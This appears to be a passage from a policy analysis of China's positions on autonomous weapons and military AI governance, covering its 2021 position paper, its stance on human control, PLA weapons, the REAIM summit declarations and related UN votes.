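The narrow definition may also have come from several sources rather than a single strategy. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's position to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. These practices push China towards different policies, so it can support a ban on LAWS while trying to keep what it considers "beneficial" uses of AI outside the ban. This explanation fits the two classes China set out in 2022 at least as well as the idea that China wants to constrain its rivals.

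### Human control, with and without "meaningful"

Mako writes that China consistently tells the expert group that LAWS must remain under "Meaningful Human Control". That would reverse China's position in 2016, when it dismissed both that phrase and "human judgement" as vague.

China's published statements do not show such a reversal. The 2022 paper uses the phrase "always under human control". The Defence Ministry's Wu Qian in 2023 and the Foreign Ministry's Sun Xiaobo in October 2026 also spoke of human control without calling it "meaningful". So did the defence spokesperson Jiang Bin, who said on 11 March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Delegates may have said "meaningful human control" in Geneva, but Mako directly quotes China only as saying "always under human control"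 and "appropriate".

The difference affects which weapons would be allowed. Mako defines meaningful human control as sufficient oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, particularly the choice of targets. The recallable munition could fail that test because nobody has judged the target it picks, but pass China's because its crew can suspend it. Mako concludes that China's approach suits human supervision better than approval of every attack.

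Jiang went further in one respect by opposing "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Taken literally, this would rule out a munition that picks human targets, even if its crew could recall it. But Jiang was answering a question about American military use of AI and did not propose a definition. The word "relevant" also leaves open which weapons he meant.

The September 2026 report requires "control and human judgment", according to the chair's account and a Turkish statement. China joined the consensus on the report, accepting one of the terms it had dismissed as vague ten years earlier. Türkiye said for the record that the words should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. China welcomed the report but did not explain how it interprets the words.

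### What the PLA builds and writes

The PLA defines AI weapons quite differently from China's diplomats. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which Kania quotes, describes a weapon that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". The recallable munition and the vehicle-hunting drone fit this definition. If "distinguish" means telling enemy targets from everything else, the runaway weapon does not fit, and no weapon could meet both definitions, because the one China would ban does not discriminate between targets. Kania notes that the PLA's thinking has moved on since the dictionary was published.

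The air force's 2018 drone-swarm contest, which also explored new combat concepts, is consistent with China's diplomatic position too, because a swarm could fly and fight without an operator and still lack several of the five characteristics. The contest shows that the air force was interested in the technology, but not that it had a swarm ready for war.

The clearest example of an autonomous weapon that the PLA has acquired is the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone described earlier, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s. The manufacturer sells it as a "fire and forget" weapon. Like the vehicle-hunting drone, it attacks only targets that match data stored in its memory, so it is roughly the kind of weapon that China's 2022 scheme has trouble classifying.

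Newer equipment is harder to assess. At the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and ground robots. The parade did not show whether software or an operator selects their targets, or whether they are in regular service. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. His allegation concerns advertising and does not establish what the drones could do or whether the PLA used them. Mako writes that China is developing many weapons its ban would not cover, but names none.

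Military writing is a better guide to what the PLA means by control. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* cautions that China's diplomatic papers provide little insight into the PLA's own views. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, therefore also examined domestic military and academic sources. They found an active debate about ethics, whose main principles include the deliberate use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security, and "Party-led human control." Control in this sense partly means obedience to the party. A commander who can direct and stop a weapon could satisfy it without approving each target.

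## The 2021 position paper and the declarations on military AI

Even a broad ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most military uses of AI. Software can search satellite images for missile launchers, rank targets for a commander or warn of an incoming attack without firing anything. REAIM (2024), the text of the Seoul summit, lists weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as uses that may deserve particular attention. The Geneva talks on LAWS cover only some AI weapons and none of the other uses listed.

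Targeting advice from software can weaken human judgement even when a person makes every decision. Suppose a program proposes 40 buildings an hour as targets, which leaves one officer 90 seconds to approve or reject each. The bombs used in the strikes are not autonomous weapons, but the officer may know little about a building beyond the program's score. The stakes are far higher with nuclear weapons, where leaders may have only minutes to act on a warning from software.

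### The paper of December 2021

China addressed military AI more broadly in a paper it submitted to the CCW in December 2021. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) contains nonbinding requests to states in eight areas.

| Area | What China asks of states | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently; do not seek "absolute military advantage" | No, because the paper gives no measure of advantage |
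| Military policy | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Barely: a war is visible, but states dispute who started it and why |
| Law and ethics | Make sure new weapons comply with the law of armed conflict; reduce civilian losses; prevent misuse | Partly: investigators can examine an attack, but states rarely publish their legal reviews |
| Technical safety | Keep weapons under human control; try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; restrict military use of AI data | Partly: an inspector with access could test a stop command |
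| Research and development | Show "self-restraint"; keep people involved throughout a weapon's life; hold humans responsible; train operators | Barely: the paper sets no limit on research |
| Risk management | Regulate by tier and category; avoid premature use of dangerous technology; limit proliferation | Partly: others can read published rules and trace some exports |
| Rule-making | Hold talks with other states, companies and organisations; work towards a universal regime | Yes, from attendance and votes |
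| Cooperation | Developed countries should help developing ones; all should remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology | Yes, because aid and export restrictions are usually public |

The requests on cooperation are among the easiest to check, and they apply mainly to other governments. China calls itself a developing country, so it would not have to provide the help requested for developing countries. The passage on barriers reads as a complaint about American technology restrictions, which by then already applied to the Chinese company Huawei.

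The request under technical safety, that people be able to suspend a weapon, would require the most of weapon designers. In 2022 China made the same ability a condition for "acceptable" autonomous weapons. But the request covers only "relevant" weapons, and China again leaves that word undefined. It would also do little about targeting software, because an officer who has 90 seconds to review each building can switch the program off at any time and may still approve whatever it proposes.

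The paper covers development as well as use, as Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative later did, but it calls only for restraint in development. In the passage on military policy, China assumes that countries will keep "developing advanced weapon systems". The paper also calls on countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each government apply its own.

### "Absolute military advantage"

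The clause on strategic security addresses "countries, especially major countries" without naming any. Chinese officials have repeated it ever since, though the English wording has varied, with "dominance" in Jiang Bin's remarks of March 2026 and "superiority" in Sun Xiaobo's speech that October. The Chinese phrase, *juedui junshi youshi*, appears in China's 2025 submission to the United Nations on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. In it, China added that major countries should not use AI to harm the "reasonable security interests" of others.

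The clause is aimed mainly at the United States. According to Xinhua, Jiang used it when a reporter asked about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of companies' AI and that American forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. President Donald Trump has made the United States easier to criticize by calling for victory in a race to "global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

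The clause addresses a real danger, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to rush its own weapons into service, or even to strike first. But neither the 2021 paper nor the 2025 document defines how large a lead counts as absolute. In practice the clause restricts the leading power most, since a country that is behind can build as fast as it likes and say that it is only catching up.

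### A paper that restricts no weapon

A government could accept everything in the 2021 paper without giving up any weapons, meeting a deadline or reporting to anyone. Most of the verbs are soft ("enhance", "strive", "bear in mind"), and a defence ministry could claim to be doing all of these things already.

One argument for the paper is that it came early. China submitted it fourteen months before the first REAIM summit, when most diplomatic attention was on autonomous weapons, and the paper raised data, proliferation and strategic miscalculation together. Governments that do not yet share a vocabulary normally begin with broad principles, and the text of the first REAIM summit does not restrict any weapon either. Other governments can also cite the published standard against China, for example if the PLA fielded a weapon that its crews could not stop.

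That defence was better in 2021 than it is now. In the 2025 document, the Chinese government again offered general principles, this time five, grouped under the slogan "human-centred military artificial intelligence". It also proposed a system of risk assessment and testing but did not describe the tests, and it left laws and regulations to each country according to its national conditions.

### The three REAIM texts

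The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. China endorsed the least demanding of the three summit texts.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main commitments | Keep humans responsible; develop national frameworks; exchange good practice | Keep human control over nuclear weapons use; develop legal reviews; prevent AI from helping the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Assess risks before deployment; test systems; keep audit trails; set clear chains of command |
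| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | One clause | Not mentioned |
| Endorsing states | 57 to more than 60 | About 60 | 35, later 45 |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |

The counts differ partly because states can join after a summit ends. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, put the figure at 40. By July, the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 names, including nuclear-armed France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. For Seoul, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in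 Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61, one more than some press reports.

The Dutch foreign minister announced more than 60 endorsements on the closing day of the summit in The Hague (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), but a month later Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reported only 57 states. Late signatures cannot explain a lower later figure, so the endorsements were evidently counted differently.

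The Reuters report from A Coruña also errs in leaving China out of the endorsers at both earlier summits. Reuters had reported in 2023 that China signed, in a dispatch the South China Morning Post published as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security likewise counted every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia among the endorsers.

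The Hague text (REAIM, 2023) was easy to accept because it mostly recognises problems and invites research. It also warns that a state which fails to adopt AI in time may suffer "a military disadvantage". The Seoul text is firmer. It says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and that states should develop effective legal reviews and take measures to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". RSIS (2025) singles out the Seoul provisions on nuclear control, legal reviews and data governance as important for future norms. The data provisions are a doubtful advance, because the Hague text already said that states should collect and use data lawfully, while the Seoul text mainly promises further discussion.

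The new nuclear clause calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers work before the decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile, and "executing" covers work after it, such as sending the order to a submarine.

### Why China declined in Seoul

The Foreign Ministry gave no reason at the time, so any explanation is inference. Its spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China had sent a delegation to explain its principles on AI governance, referred them to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and said China would stay open and constructive.

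China's well-documented preference for the United Nations cannot by itself explain the refusal. China also recommended working through the UN in February 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, but still endorsed The Hague's text. Its 2025 document also welcomed "inclusive" discussion platforms set up by others.

Distrust of American allies is also a plausible reason. The Netherlands and South Korea are both US allies, and the Seoul text acknowledges an American-led declaration on military AI that China had not joined. Beijing may also have read the clause on "irresponsible actors" as an argument for export controls, although the clause protects access to civilian AI. But the Netherlands had also led the first summit, and on 24 December 2024, three months after Seoul, China voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the Dutch and South Koreans had sponsored. The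 General Assembly's record of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) shows 159 states in favour, including the United States, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstaining. China could evidently accept a text from these governments when it came through the UN and called for less.

Much of the press coverage focused on the nuclear clause. Fortune ran an Agence France-Presse report under the title *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) had the same focus. Both titles make a clause in one of the text's twenty paragraphs sound like the whole agreement, and neither establishes that China declined because of it.

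Less than ten weeks later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Both governments' accounts of the meeting also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is close to the language of China's 2021 paper. So China did not object to the principle that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It may still have objected to the Seoul clause because that clause goes further.

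Suppose, for example, that early-warning software alone classifies a radar signal as an attack and passes the warning to a president, who decides whether to respond. This arrangement satisfies the Lima statement because the president makes the decision, but it doesn't satisfy the Seoul clause, because no person helped classify the signal, an action critical to informing that decision. A nuclear power that wanted to automate its warning systems, or to say nothing about them, could therefore agree to the Lima statement and refuse the Seoul clause.

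China's later abstention on a nuclear command resolution fits this reading. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons, including its communications. Mexico had tabled the resolution, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom were among the nine that voted against it, according to the United Nations record.

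The vote is weak evidence of what China would let machines do, though. France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution even though its preamble attributes to them a policy worded almost identically to the Seoul clause. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that they and the United States objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, while Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. The paper describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear states.

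The nuclear clause may well have contributed to China's refusal in Seoul, but China also declined the A Coruña text, which contains no such clause even though an expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on the subject.

### A Coruña

Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation to Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the ministry's account of his remarks. In that account, Li said countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN. He said China would "advance military intelligentization" in line with its security needs, refrain from an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". The account does not explain why China declined to join the declaration.

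On transparency, at least, REAIM (2026) asked for little more than Li promised. It invites states to share information about national policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and to consider exchange visits and crisis communications. It asks more of armed forces internally, where they should keep audit trails, report incidents and update risk assessments as systems change. It also says that decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, which is relevant to the officer with 90 seconds per building in a way that China's stop command is not.

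Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave reasons that the ministry had not. According to Geopolitechs' summary of Jin's article, Jin thought that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of early adopters and wanted to keep room for its own military AI. Jin also suggested that both powers feared rivals would sign and then cheat. The complaint about vagueness applies equally to China's own 2021 paper. The wish to keep room for development is easier to believe, since the A Coruña text was more specific than its predecessors. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, though she was not referring specifically to China.

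The American refusal made China's less conspicuous than it had been in Seoul. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* advises middle powers to continue the summits regardless of how far the United States and China take part. RSIS found no sign of who, if anyone, would host a fourth summit.

### The American declaration and the UN

China also stayed out of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States announced at the summit in The Hague. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that 45 countries had signed up to its ten measures by November 2023. Analysts quoted in the article said China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. The declaration's first version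 contained the nuclear sentence that later appeared in Seoul. The United States removed it before November and China still did not join, which is a further reason to doubt that the nuclear wording was the main obstacle.

China and the United States have moved apart at the UN since 2024. When the First Committee took up a second general resolution on military AI in November 2025, the United States was one of five countries to vote against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Klare. China did not vote against the resolution. It gave up little by not doing so, because the resolution imposed no limits and mainly arranged three days of talks, and Beijing could present itself as the more cooperative power.

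Jiang's remarks in March 2026 had the same effect. Jiang criticised American practice and opposed letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", but did not say how much influence would be excessive. The remarks were among the few Chinese statements to address decision support as well as weapons. Jiang also promised that China would work with others on governance "centered on the UN".

The talks took place in Geneva over three days that June. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend and asked for a framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Such a framework would include the United States, which had voted against holding the talks.
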